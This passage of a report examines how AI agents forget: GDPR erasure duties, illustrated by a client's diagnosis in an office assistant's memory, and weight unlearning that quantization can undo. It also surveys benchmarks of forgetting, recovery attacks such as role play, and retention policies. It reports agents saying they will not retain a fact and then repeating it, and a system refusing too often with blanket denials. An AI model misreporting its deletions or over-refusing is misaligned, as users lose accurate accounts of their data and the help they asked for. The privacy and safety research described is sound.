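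The parties eventually agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI must keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever those accounts are.

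As a result, OpenAI no longer had to keep a chat written from Lyon and deleted in June 2025, but it still had to keep one written from Ohio and deleted the same day.

OpenAI would have had trouble justifying its compliance with the order under the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, which doesn't cover American court orders. The exception for legal claims has no such limit in its text, but it is unsettled whether that exception could justify keeping every European user's deleted chats for a lawsuit in New York. The October agreement made that question less urgent.

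OpenAI says it locked the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could enter, and could use them only to meet legal obligations. This resembles the arrangement where an agent forgets but a record survives. It worked as a restriction on use, but the users had asked for deletion. Someone who deletes a chat about a divorce may care less about whether ChatGPT brings it up again than about whether any lawyer can ever read it.

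ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein later upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. According to the National Law Review, he rejected the company's privacy objection partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to it. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes the accusation that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and hid its tools for searching them. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

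If an operator deletes logs on a timer after a lawsuit begins, its opponents may accuse it of destroying evidence, but if it keeps them, a court may order it to hand over its users' conversations to strangers.

### The client's request, step by step

Suppose the office is in an EU country and none of the assistant's memories expire. The client, a self-employed designer, was going to meet Alice in a hotel conference room. On day 5 the client wrote that she was starting chemotherapy and couldn't come. The hotel charged a cancellation fee, which was the 480-euro invoice the assistant paid on day 10. The assistant also made Alice a second promise, to arrange a new meeting. It logged: "Client in chemotherapy, meeting off. Paid hotel 480 euros. Will rebook for Alice when client recovers." On day 60, the client asks the office to erase everything about her illness.

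The office should first block the memory so that the assistant can't use it, and then look for every copy. Besides the memory store and the log, it should check the client's email, the entry for Alice's promise, any summary of that day's work, the backups and whatever the assistant's provider holds. The office has one month to answer the client. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex, but it has to tell her so within the first month.

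She almost certainly has a ground for erasure. The office noted her illness in order to deal with the meeting, which it has now done, so point (a) of Article 17(1) applies. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a firm also needs her explicit consent, or another of the reasons listed there, to store her health data. Mentioning chemotherapy in an email is hardly explicit consent to a lasting entry in an AI agent's memory. The office may therefore never have had the right to save this information, in which case point (d) would also apply.

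Then it has to check the exceptions for each piece of information separately, since they cover only what is necessary. It can keep some parts of the one-line log entry but must erase others.

| Information | What the office should do | Reason | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness in the assistant's memory | Delete it | Article 17(1)(a), and perhaps (d) | Fairly clear |
| The hotel's invoice and the payment | Keep them for as long as bookkeeping law requires | Article 17(3)(b) | Clear, if a specific national law requires it |
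| The user's 500-euro limit | Keep it | It isn't about the client | Clear |
| "In chemotherapy" in the log | Replace with "client cancelled" | No exception needs the diagnosis | Clear in principle, less so for logs that nobody can edit |
| The promise to Alice | Keep it, in other words | It can do without the illness | Fairly clear |
| The client's email | Delete the passage, or lock it away if there is a real dispute over the fee | Article 17(3)(e) | Unsettled how concrete the dispute must be |

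The payment is still easy to explain. A reviewer can see the invoice, the limit, the transfer, the date and the fact that the client cancelled, without knowing why she cancelled. But the record of the information available to the assistant is no longer complete. The office should note in the log that it removed something at a person's request, and on which day, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake the gap for tampering.

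Replacing her name with "client 14" would not be enough, because everybody in a small office would know who that is. The EDPB criticises organisations that present this kind of partial masking as deletion. "Client cancelled on medical grounds" would also fail, because it is still information about her health.

In a log with chained codes, changing an entry breaks the chain. The office can avoid this by storing the text separately and chaining only the codes, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. But a leftover code might still count as personal data if somebody could link it back to the client. A firm that wants both tamper-proof logs and easy erasure has to plan for this before the first request arrives.

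The promise to Alice doesn't justify keeping the diagnosis. Article 17(3) makes no exception for promises, and the assistant can do what it promised without knowing about the chemotherapy. It has to delete "when client recovers", but it can substitute "when client proposes a new date", which would serve Alice nearly as well. If the client wants no further contact with the office, the meeting can't take place and the promise's condition can't be met. The assistant should then tell Alice that the meeting won't happen, without giving the reason.

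The email is the most doubtful item. Suppose the office passes the hotel's fee on to the client, and she refuses to pay because her contract waives such fees in case of illness. Her message is then evidence, and the office may keep it for that dispute, where the assistant can't access it. If there is no dispute, the office can only argue that there might be one some day. Article 17(3)(e) doesn't specify how likely a claim has to be. But nearly any record might matter in a future lawsuit, so if a bare possibility were enough, the right to erasure would cover very little.

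The office has to tell the client what it has deleted, what it has kept and why, and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. It should keep proof of the deletion that doesn't repeat the deleted text. It also needs to keep a short entry with a little information about the client, so that restoring a backup doesn't undo the deletion.

The two EU laws become harder to reconcile when the agent is high-risk. Suppose that in 2028 the office uses a new hiring agent, and the log of one ranking contains a remark about an applicant's illness. She asks for erasure after two months. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires the office to keep the log for six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR lets the office refuse erasure if another EU law obliges it to keep the data. Each provision makes an exception for the other law, and no court has had to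 choose between them because the logging duty doesn't apply until December 2027. The most sensible reading is probably that the duty to log counts as a legal obligation, but only for information that the log must contain.

In this case the mention of the illness may need to stay in the log. If the remark lowered the applicant's rank, it is her best evidence of discrimination, and erasing it would destroy her case. Article 18 would let her ask the office to keep the remark solely for her legal claim instead, but she can't make that choice without knowing what the log contains. Some of the organisations in the EDPB's survey let people see their data before asking for erasure and warn them about the consequences of permanent deletion. An office with a hiring agent should do both before it deletes the remark.

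## Whether deletion removes the information

Even after an office deletes a client's diagnosis from the assistant's memory, the log and the email, a colleague might still be able to learn it. The diagnosis could survive in summaries, backups and notes that each look harmless, or in the weights of a model trained on the conversation. Research has concentrated on the weights. The survey by Ding and colleagues includes 112 works on what they call recoverability, almost all of them about unlearning in weights rather than deleting what an agent derived from a memory.

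### Unlearning in a model's weights

Training adjusts billions of weights slightly for each batch of text, so nobody can look up the weights that hold one sentence and delete them. The surest way to remove unwanted text is to retrain the model without it, so researchers judge other methods against a retrained model.

Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ a model trained on everything except $F$. Chance plays a role in training, so the same data can produce slightly different models, and the standard compares probability distributions, written $\mathcal{L}$, rather than single models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if the resulting model $\Theta'$ satisfies

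$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})$$

and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$ on some chosen measure:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

SISA, an exact method from 2021, reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and saves checkpoints along the way. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the last checkpoint before the document was used. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the overhead is too high for large language models.

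Developers of large models mostly use approximate methods, which start from the finished model. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Too much gradient ascent damages the model's general abilities, so a later method called NPO makes smaller adjustments for a passage once the model is unlikely to produce it.

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, tests such methods with facts about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can train a reference model that has never seen some of the facts, then check whether the unlearned model rates right and wrong answers as the reference model does. Yoon, Jun and No complain that several later papers dropped the reference model and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question about the invented authors would do very well on that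 measure. The three researchers would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods judged against retraining and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal.

The distinction matters in practice because suppressed knowledge often comes back. Rephrasing a question or asking it in another language can recover the knowledge, as can a little further training on something else. Quantizing the model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can also restore it.

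Rounding a model's weights to 4-bit precision can undo nearly all of an unlearning update, because the update changes each weight by much less than the gap between permitted values. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large unlearning update changes each weight by about $10^{-6}$, while the permitted values are about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ apart. A change 840 times smaller than the gap will move a weight to a different value only about once in 840 cases. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value with or without unlearning, and that in some settings more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge returned.

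Not every method has this weakness. *KUDA* (2026) changes how the model represents the unwanted knowledge internally, and its forgetting mostly survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models were somewhat less generally useful. Full retraining still protects privacy much better. In *TRACE* (2026), an attacker could exactly reconstruct 5% of the deleted passages after retraining, compared with 27.5% to 51% after NPO, depending on the attacker's access.

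Even a retrained model can reveal the information if it learns the same thing from other texts. Cooper and colleagues warned policymakers in 2024 that taking data out of a model and keeping the information out of its answers are different goals. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prefer a model that trained on people's data but comes with a statistical guarantee that it won't reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal those facts. They also point out that a developer could forge a training history in which a model never used certain data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) adds that behaving like a retrained model doesn't prove what a model was trained on.

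For a user who reaches the model only through a provider's website, a guarantee about the model's answers is probably more useful than one about its weights. But it covers only the kinds of questions its assumptions allow for, and it gives little protection if someone steals the weights. It also doesn't help someone who objects to the provider having used the data at all.

### When the weights matter to an agent

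None of this helps with the diagnosis the assistant saved on day 5, because it is in the memory store, not the weights. The weights matter once somebody fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on the assistant's sessions. The provider might do this, or the office might do it to teach a small model its own procedures. The diagnosis could then be in both the memory store and the weights.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system that handles both memory and weights, using a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. After unlearning, a search of the memory returned none of the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions on the forgotten material correctly. An empty search result is therefore no evidence that the information is gone from the weights. The 73% isn't necessarily a failure of unlearning, because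 a medical model may well know those answers from elsewhere.

An office that wants to fine-tune can make later deletion easier by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the main model unchanged. If the client asks for erasure, the office can delete every copy of the adapter and train a new one without her messages. This exact retraining is practical because the adapter is small, but it requires the office to have kept the other training data.

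### Asking an agent to forget

Asking the agent is the simplest way to delete a memory, but it can fail. In one example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user tells ChatGPT a fact and asks it to forget it, but the fact reappears in the next exchange. In another, a user removes a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot replies that it won't retain the fact, then mentions it again because it is still in the chat history. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

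*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests whether systems forget information on request, using a benchmark called Bemula. Its 50 long conversations contain 135 requests to forget, ranging from a single fact to everything about a topic or a period. Each conversation also has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the control version. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

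After each conversation, the researchers ask the system about the deleted fact directly and through five kinds of attack, such as role play and yes-or-no guessing. They also check that it still knows other facts and can learn a new fact of the same kind. A request passes only if every answer is right.

| System and model | Requested facts forgotten | Attacks resisted | Other facts kept | Requests passed |
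|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5% | 4.7% | 80.0% | 0% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.9% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| LightMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.9% | 10.4% | 94.0% | 0% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.6% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| Whole history in context, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.6% | 32.9% | 46.0% | 0.7% |

The best pass rate, 1.5%, is two requests out of 135. The rule is strict, since a system with a 90% chance of getting each of ten independent questions right would pass only 35% of the time. But the separate scores are also poor, with no system resisting more than 35.7% of the attacks.

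Systems that kept other facts well usually forgot little of what they were asked to forget. In the simplest one, which only stores and searches messages, the request to forget becomes one more stored message. LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna instead deleted facts that nobody had mentioned in a request, including a user's street address. Its 20% score for keeping other facts exaggerates the damage, because the benchmark also counts facts that the system failed to recall in the control version, where LangMem recalled only about half of the target facts.

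The model with the whole history in its context window couldn't delete anything, so it could only decline to answer, and it did so too often. In 66 of its 81 failures to recall other facts, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information. An office assistant that reacted this way to the client's request might also deny knowing about its promise to Alice, even though the record of the promise was still in its context window.

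Requests to replace a fact with a new one had much higher success rates, at least 61.9% on the two stronger models. But the old value usually remained in the store, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attacks aimed at it.

### Copies and summaries

A deletion tool that works as designed can still miss copies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested this at the software company Workday. They hid random codes in conversations and had the memory system save the key facts from each session. They then deleted the codes from the original messages and tried to get the agent to reveal them.

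Deleting only the original messages made no measurable difference. When the agent had summaries of key facts, it revealed about 20% of the codes before the deletion and just over 20% after it. Removing the codes from the summaries as well reduced this to zero, whether the researchers rewrote the summaries, dropped them or replaced the codes with a redaction mark.

Summarizing had already protected most of the codes, because the summaries left them out. In a larger test with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the agent revealed codes 73% of the time with raw messages and 29% with key facts. A diagnosis is much more likely than a random code to count as a key fact, so the 20% may be too low for the information people most want to delete. The test also looked only for exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase such as "client in cancer treatment". It used only 50 conversation histories and didn't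 cover caches, the temporary copies that software keeps to save time.

More copies may remain in storage that users don't see. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) note in *Forget the Lineage* that a database may leave deleted text on disk until it needs the space. Search indexes often only mark an entry as deleted. The delete operation in mem0 version 2.2.1 even writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

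In one experiment, researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write the memories. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into a summary or an extracted fact. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files could still recover something about 70 of them, though sometimes only the topic. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 exposed, because the summaries had separate keys that were not destroyed.

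### Erasing everything the agent derived

If copies can turn up anywhere, the safest rule is to delete everything the information might have influenced. Ohrimenko proposes keeping a graph that records which messages were in the context window when the model wrote each reply. Suppose a user says "I live in Paris" and later asks for restaurant tips. If the user deletes the first message, the software uses the graph to find and delete the tips too, along with any reply the model wrote with those tips in its context. If it removed only the messages that mention Paris, anyone could guess the city from the remaining tips.

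Ameur and colleagues do the same with encryption. Their system computes the key of a derived memory $d$ from the keys of all the entries the model had in front of it, its parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$, plus a secret of its own, $r_d$:

$$k_d = H(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, r_d)$$

$H$ is a one-way function, so nobody can compute $k_d$ without every parent's key. Destroying one message's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located. In the test, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. An office would have to keep the old keys out of its backups, though, or restoring a backup would undo the deletion. The method also doesn't help if the client mentioned her illness in another message that the office keeps.

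The cost is the loss of unrelated memories. A summary of a session depends on every message in that session, and if the model also read earlier summaries, it depends on the messages behind those too. If a memory depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When the probability $p$ of deleting each message is 1%, a memory that depends on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that depends on a hundred has a 37% chance. Measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

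Losing so many summaries halved the agent's score on questions whose evidence was still in the original messages, from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model rewrote the lost summaries from the remaining messages, the score returned to 27.9. Smaller windows seem to be the better solution because, in a test with a smaller model, they also gave better answers before any deletion.

Ameur and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that traces each memory to only the three entries it most resembles. It erased far fewer memories, but the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets leaked with whole-session summaries.

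Neither study covered commitments, but under their rules a promise counts as derived from whatever was in the context window when the agent wrote it. When the office assistant told Alice it would arrange a new meeting, its context window included the client's email about her chemotherapy. Under the strict rule, erasing the email also erases the promise and its entry in the commitment ledger. Rewriting the summaries wouldn't reliably restore the promise, because the message that made it is gone too. The best remaining evidence might be a reply from Alice thanking the assistant.

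Ohrimenko suggests that users could first see everything a deletion would remove. Software could check that list for open promises and stop the deletion if it found one. Somebody would then have to restate the promise without the diagnosis. It is better for a person to do this, because if the assistant did it with the client's email in its context window, the new wording would also depend on the email.

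### Secrets that follow from harmless records

Tracing copies doesn't help when a secret can be inferred from records that never came from the disclosure. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 456 secrets for this problem. In one, a company hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. No single record reveals this, but it can be inferred from four together: a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, a dinner record that names her husband, and a staff list that gives his job.

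The researchers designed each secret and its evidence by hand and had GPT-6 phrase the messages. The conversations run for one to three months and average 2,893 messages. Each secret has about eight pieces of evidence, and about sixteen different combinations of them reveal it.

The researchers measure recovery in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model can still identify using the memory system's own search, which shows what the assistant might tell a colleague. Residual recovery is the share it can identify when they skip the search and give it all the surviving evidence, which shows what someone with access to the store could work out.

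The tests covered five memory designs, four models and three levels of deletion. In the table, the simple store is a design that keeps every message word for word, and the ranges cover the four models.

| Messages deleted | Native recovery, simple store | Residual recovery, simple store | Residual recovery, all five designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91–95% | 100% | 94–100% |
| Those that state the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% | 85–99% |
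| Ten more, by search rank | 19–23% | 59–62% | 48–86% |
| Ten more, chosen by the model | 8–11% | 41–46% | 39–76% |

After deletion, the simple store still held evidence for more than four in ten secrets, but asking it questions recovered only about one in ten. A user who checked this way would conclude that deletion had nearly worked. Cleanup makes this kind of check less reliable because it removes the records that a search finds easily and leaves the ones it misses.

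Residual recovery makes the task somewhat easy for the model by giving it exactly the relevant records and a question with four possible answers. A thief would have to suspect that there was a secret and find the evidence. But an average conversation is only 116,000 tokens long, so a current model could read it all at once. It is unknown how many secrets in real offices leave such evidence.

Deletion mostly failed because the search missed about half of the evidence. The search returned twenty candidate messages, and the model chose ten to delete. On a subset of 144 secrets, with the simple store and the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, deleting all twenty candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%. Letting the model choose ten from sixty candidates lowered it to 39.6%, and fewer of the deleted messages were unrelated.

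Even so, in the three more elaborate memory systems, about 64% of the model's ten extra deletions were messages unrelated to the secret. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what the agent could no longer do as a result. A promise that mentions the client would be at particular risk of deletion, since the search picks messages that resemble the request.

### When the smallest deletion is a promise

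A complete deletion doesn't have to remove every piece of evidence. It has to break every combination that reveals the secret. Zhang and colleagues call a set of evidence records that does this a cut. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of revealing combinations, a set of records $X$ is a cut when

$$X \cap S \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

In words, $X$ must contain at least one record from each combination. The message that states the secret has to go as well.

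Suppose a secret can be inferred from records 1 and 2 together, or from records 2 and 3 together. Deleting record 2 prevents both inferences. If the secret can also be inferred from records 1 and 3, two of the three records must be deleted.

| Combinations that reveal the secret | Smallest cuts | A cut that spares record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | {2} | {1, 3} |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3} | {1, 3} |

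Now suppose record 2 is the assistant's promise to Alice: "I'll set up your meeting once the client no longer needs Jonas to drive her on Tuesdays." Record 1 is an email in which a colleague mentions that Jonas volunteers as a driver for cancer patients. Record 3 is the charity's list of drivers, which includes him. Either record, combined with the promise, reveals why the client needs a driver. Records 1 and 3 together reveal nothing about her, so this is the case in the table's upper row.

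A program that deletes as few records as possible would delete the promise. This would keep the client's secret, but nobody would arrange the meeting Alice is expecting. This is an inference from the definition of a cut, as the *MEMCUT* experiments did not test promises.

The program could avoid this by counting the harm of each deletion instead of the number of records. Let $w_i$ be the harm of losing record $i$. The program then looks for the cut with the smallest total:

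$$\min_X \sum_{i \in X} w_i$$

If losing the promise counts as 5 and losing either of the other records counts as 1, deleting record 2 gives a total loss of 5, while deleting records 1 and 3 gives a total loss of 2, so the option with the smaller loss keeps the promise. In the lower row of the table, keeping the promise doesn't even require an extra deletion.

A real office has no list of revealing combinations. Zhang and colleagues spent at least twelve hours on each of their fifteen conversations to produce one. Without such a list, software can only guess which records matter, so it shouldn't delete a record of an open promise without asking someone. That person can often solve the problem by removing Jonas from the promise, as the office removed the chemotherapy, so the other two records can stay.

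### What "forgotten" should mean

These studies use the same word for several different outcomes. For the client's illness, there are at least four standards an office could adopt.

| Standard | How to test it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not said | Ask the assistant about her health | A different question or a thief brings it out |
| Not retrievable | Search every store, summary and backup | Someone infers it from other records |
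| Not inferable | Give a model all the remaining records and ask | The assistant still acts on it without any record of why |
| No longer influential | Rerun the assistant's history without the information and compare | The comparison also removes things that should stay |

Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between what remains readable, what someone could reconstruct and what still affects decisions. Information can keep affecting decisions after nobody can read or reconstruct it. For example, the assistant may have saved a rule such as "offer this client afternoon appointments" because of her treatment. Nobody could infer cancer from that rule, but the illness still affects when the assistant schedules her. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim can remain active after the system has removed the conversation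 that supported it.

The right standard for deletion depends on why someone wants the information gone. If a web page has planted an instruction to recommend a particular company, the user needs the instruction to stop influencing the assistant's advice, but an old log can still show that it existed. If the user has lifted a spending limit, the assistant only needs to stop applying it, and the record should stay in case of a dispute.

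The aim with the client's diagnosis is to keep people from learning it, so "not said" is too weak a standard. An assistant would meet it by declining to answer, or if its search happened to miss the evidence. "Not inferable" is closer to what she is asking for.

Removing all influence of the client's illness would go too far. The assistant promised Alice a new meeting only because the client fell ill, so in a rerun of its history without the illness, the original meeting would have taken place and there would be no promise. Restoring the assistant to that state would delete something it owes Alice, who had no part in the client's request. It would also delete the 480-euro cancellation fee from the assistant's history, although the money has left the account. An agent that keeps commitments has to preserve some effects of the information it forgets and record them in words that don't reveal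 that information.

"Not inferable" can't be absolute either. Even after careful rewording, the office's records show that a client cancelled a meeting, that the office paid the hotel and that the meeting hasn't yet taken place. A colleague might guess that the client was ill. A reasonable test would be to give a model these records and those of other clients who cancelled, and ask it why each one did. If it names illness no more often for this client than for the others, the remaining records reveal little. If it names cancer, some record still needs rewording or deleting.

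## Which memories should expire and when

When the client asked for erasure, the office had to search for copies, reword a promise and guess what a colleague could still work out. It could have avoided most of this if the assistant had deleted the client's diagnosis soon after dealing with the cancelled meeting. But deleting everything that early would have erased the promises to Alice as well. A better policy weighs the harm that keeping a memory might cause against what someone would lose if it were deleted.

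### A rule for keeping or forgetting

A simple rule is to forget an item when the expected harm of keeping it for another period exceeds the chance that somebody will need it times the loss if it is missing. Let $h$ be the chance that the item does harm during the period, $H$ the size of the harm, $p$ the chance of need and $L$ the loss. The agent should forget the item if

$$hH > pL$$

The numbers in this table are only illustrative. They assume a period of one month and an arbitrary unit of harm.

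| Item | Expected harm of keeping it | Expected loss from forgetting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's illness | 0.5% × 200 = 1 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | Forget |
| The promise to Alice | 0.1% × 200 = 0.2 | 90% × 50 = 45 | Keep |

The memory of the illness would be worth keeping if the chance of needing it rose above 10%, as it might while the assistant was still planning around her treatment. The assistant should keep the memory of the promise even if that memory were 200 times as likely to do harm.

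Both sides of the comparison have to cover the same period. On day 33, almost certainly no one will need the promise about the day-60 budget within the next week, so a program that looked only one week ahead would delete it. The program has to look ahead to the due date and count the harm up to then as well.

*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that deleting a memory removes any chance to reconsider its value, whereas an agent that keeps the memory can decide again later. This favors keeping an item when the reasons for keeping and deleting it are about equally strong. The argument is weaker for secrets, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis.

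$p$ is the hardest number to estimate. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with test questions, *Causal Memory Policy* finds that about one in thirty questions needs a particular memory. Averaging over all questions therefore makes most memories look nearly worthless, while judging each memory by the question it helps most makes nearly all of them look worth keeping. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) describes a related error, in which software removes something a later step depends on because it doesn't resemble the current question. Estimating $p$ is much easier for promises because the text states the condition or due date.

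The rule also adds up harms that fall on different people. Suppose the assistant promised Ben a list of restaurants, and its note of the promise includes a kidney condition he mentioned. The risk of leaking his condition could easily outweigh the value of the list, and under the rule the assistant would then forget its promise. Ben can release the assistant from that promise, but a calculation can't. The assistant could send the list straight away, remove the condition from the note or ask Ben whether he still wants the list. For promises, the rule can help decide what to store and where, but not whether to drop the obligation.

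### Why age suits facts better than promises

Many facts go out of date at a fairly steady rate. If 5% of an office's contacts change jobs each month, a note about someone's employer has a 54% chance of being right after a year. Age is an easy and reasonable guide to when such notes should expire. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea for memories whose usefulness decays exponentially with the time since their last use. If the memories are otherwise equally valuable and equally long, the best policy is to delete the least recently used first.

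A promise stays important until the assistant keeps it, the person it was made to releases the assistant, or its condition can no longer come true. Its importance then falls to almost nothing within a day. The assistant's promise to send Alice the audited figures is 44 days old when the auditor signs, and the assistant may not have used the note once, but that is the day the promise matters most. The age of a user's spending limit doesn't indicate its importance either.

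Disuse is no better a guide, because a commitment can go unused for weeks and still be binding. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), many systems avoid deleting some rarely used memories when storage is cheap. But keeping everything to preserve commitments still creates a privacy risk, because the system also keeps sensitive information such as medical diagnoses.

### Six policies compared

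An operator can combine several of the following policies, and probably should.

| Policy | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime for everything | Nothing past the limit, which makes it easy to check | Losing open promises and limits along with the illness |
| Lifetimes by type | Commitments that the software has labelled correctly | Losing a promise that it filed as an ordinary fact |
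| Expiry on fulfilment | Open promises of any age | Deleting a promise after a false report that it is done |
| Asking the user before expiry | Anything the user recognises as still needed | Careless answers, or answers from someone without the right to give them |
| Keeping an item but barring its use | Old versions and evidence | A search that ignores the bar, or a thief who reads the store |
| A recoverable archive | Exact originals | An agent that never thinks to look, and the same thief |

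If each type of memory had its own lifetime, a record of an illness could expire in weeks while a promise stayed. But one entry often contains both. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agent memory, lets an operator write policies in plain language, which a model applies to each new entry. Under "Do not retain the user's health information", it drops an entry about a medication schedule. A user who relies on the agent for pill reminders would hardly want that. The framework can currently only store or drop whole entries, so it couldn't delete the mention of chemotherapy from an entry and keep the promise to rebook for Alice when the client recovers.

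If an agent deletes a promise as soon as it ends, a copy may survive in a summary or a calendar. The agent has to keep the record of the promise's release for at least as long as that copy exists. Otherwise it may act on a cancelled promise, like the agent in *Knowing the Store* (2026) that finds a user's plan for a Saturday hike but misses the cancellation.

The report that a promise is finished can also be wrong. *MoM* (2026) tests a similar error with the locations of objects. A mistaken update changes an object's recorded location, and a later message withdraws the update without repeating the original location. A memory system that kept earlier versions recovered the original location every time, and the same system without them never did. An archive of the raw messages recovered it in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came immediately and in 92.0% after 32 unrelated events. Similarly,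 if a colleague wrongly tells the assistant that Alice already has her figures and the assistant deletes the promise to send them, it would be unable to recover the promise when the colleague withdraws the claim. Keeping closed promises for a few more weeks would be an easy precaution.

If an assistant saved ten memories a day and asked the user before each one expired, it would ask about 300 questions a month, and most people would soon approve them unread. It makes more sense to ask only about commitments. Even then, the user can confirm that the 500-euro limit still applies but can't say on Alice's behalf that she no longer wants her figures.

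Barring an item from use is what European law calls restriction, and it suits records that only a reviewer should see. But the software has to enforce the bar. In an example from *Memory Tax* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that they collect antique maps and later wants to know where to buy vintage prints. MAGMA, a memory system, retrieves a note that the user wants this information forgotten or ignored, and the assistant then recommends antique maps that "would fit perfectly with your collection". The note meant to stop the assistant from using the fact ended up reminding it. (In a companion example, MAGMA respected such a request and an ordinary search didn't.)

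For the archive, the practical question is whether the agent will find what it needs in time. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compares keeping an item's content with keeping only a pointer to it. In a simplified form, let $c_{\text{keep}}$ and $c_{\text{ptr}}$ be the costs of holding each, including privacy risk, and let $q$ be the chance that looking up the original fails. If the agent uses the content equally well either way, it should keep the content when

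$$c_{\text{keep}} - c_{\text{ptr}} < p\,q\,L$$

With the illustrative numbers above and no penalty for storing a pointer, this means the agent should keep the full record of its promise to Alice in the active store if lookup fails more than about once in 225 attempts. An agent that has to remember to look will fail far more often than that. The record of the illness should leave the active store however unreliable lookup is, because keeping it carries a penalty of 1 and its absence carries a penalty of at most 0.2.

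### What the experiments measured

Four studies from the past year tested ways of forgetting. None measured whether an agent kept its promises or obeyed a user's lasting limits, so they support the policies above only indirectly.

Alqithami's study comes closest because it scores completed goals. It presents a memory design called MaRS and a benchmark called FiFA. MaRS sorts memories into events, general facts, facts about people, and tasks. When the store exceeds its size limit, the software gives each item the score

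$$\text{score} = \frac{U - \lambda s}{w}$$

where $U$ is its estimated usefulness, $s$ its sensitivity from 0 to 1, $w$ its length in tokens and $\lambda$ the weight given to privacy. Policies that use this score remove the lowest-scoring items first. An overriding rule forbids deleting anything that an active goal depends on, unless a summary contains the same information. That would cover much of what a promise needs. But a task record in MaRS lists the goal, its status, its priority, its deadline and what it depends on, with no field for a creditor, so the software couldn't tell who may cancel it.

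FiFA simulates groups of 15 agents in settings such as joint projects and crises. Alqithami planned 300 runs, which combine six policies, five size limits and ten repetitions. The results cover five of the policies:

| Policy | Overall score | Coherence | Goals completed | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at random | 0.635 | 0.667 | 7.8% | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| Delete the oldest | 0.602 | 0.529 | 6.1% | 0.752 | 0.941 |
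| Delete the least important | 0.601 | 0.604 | 7.1% | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Delete the least recently used | 0.590 | 0.501 | 5.8% | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 6.9% | 0.768 | 0.730 |

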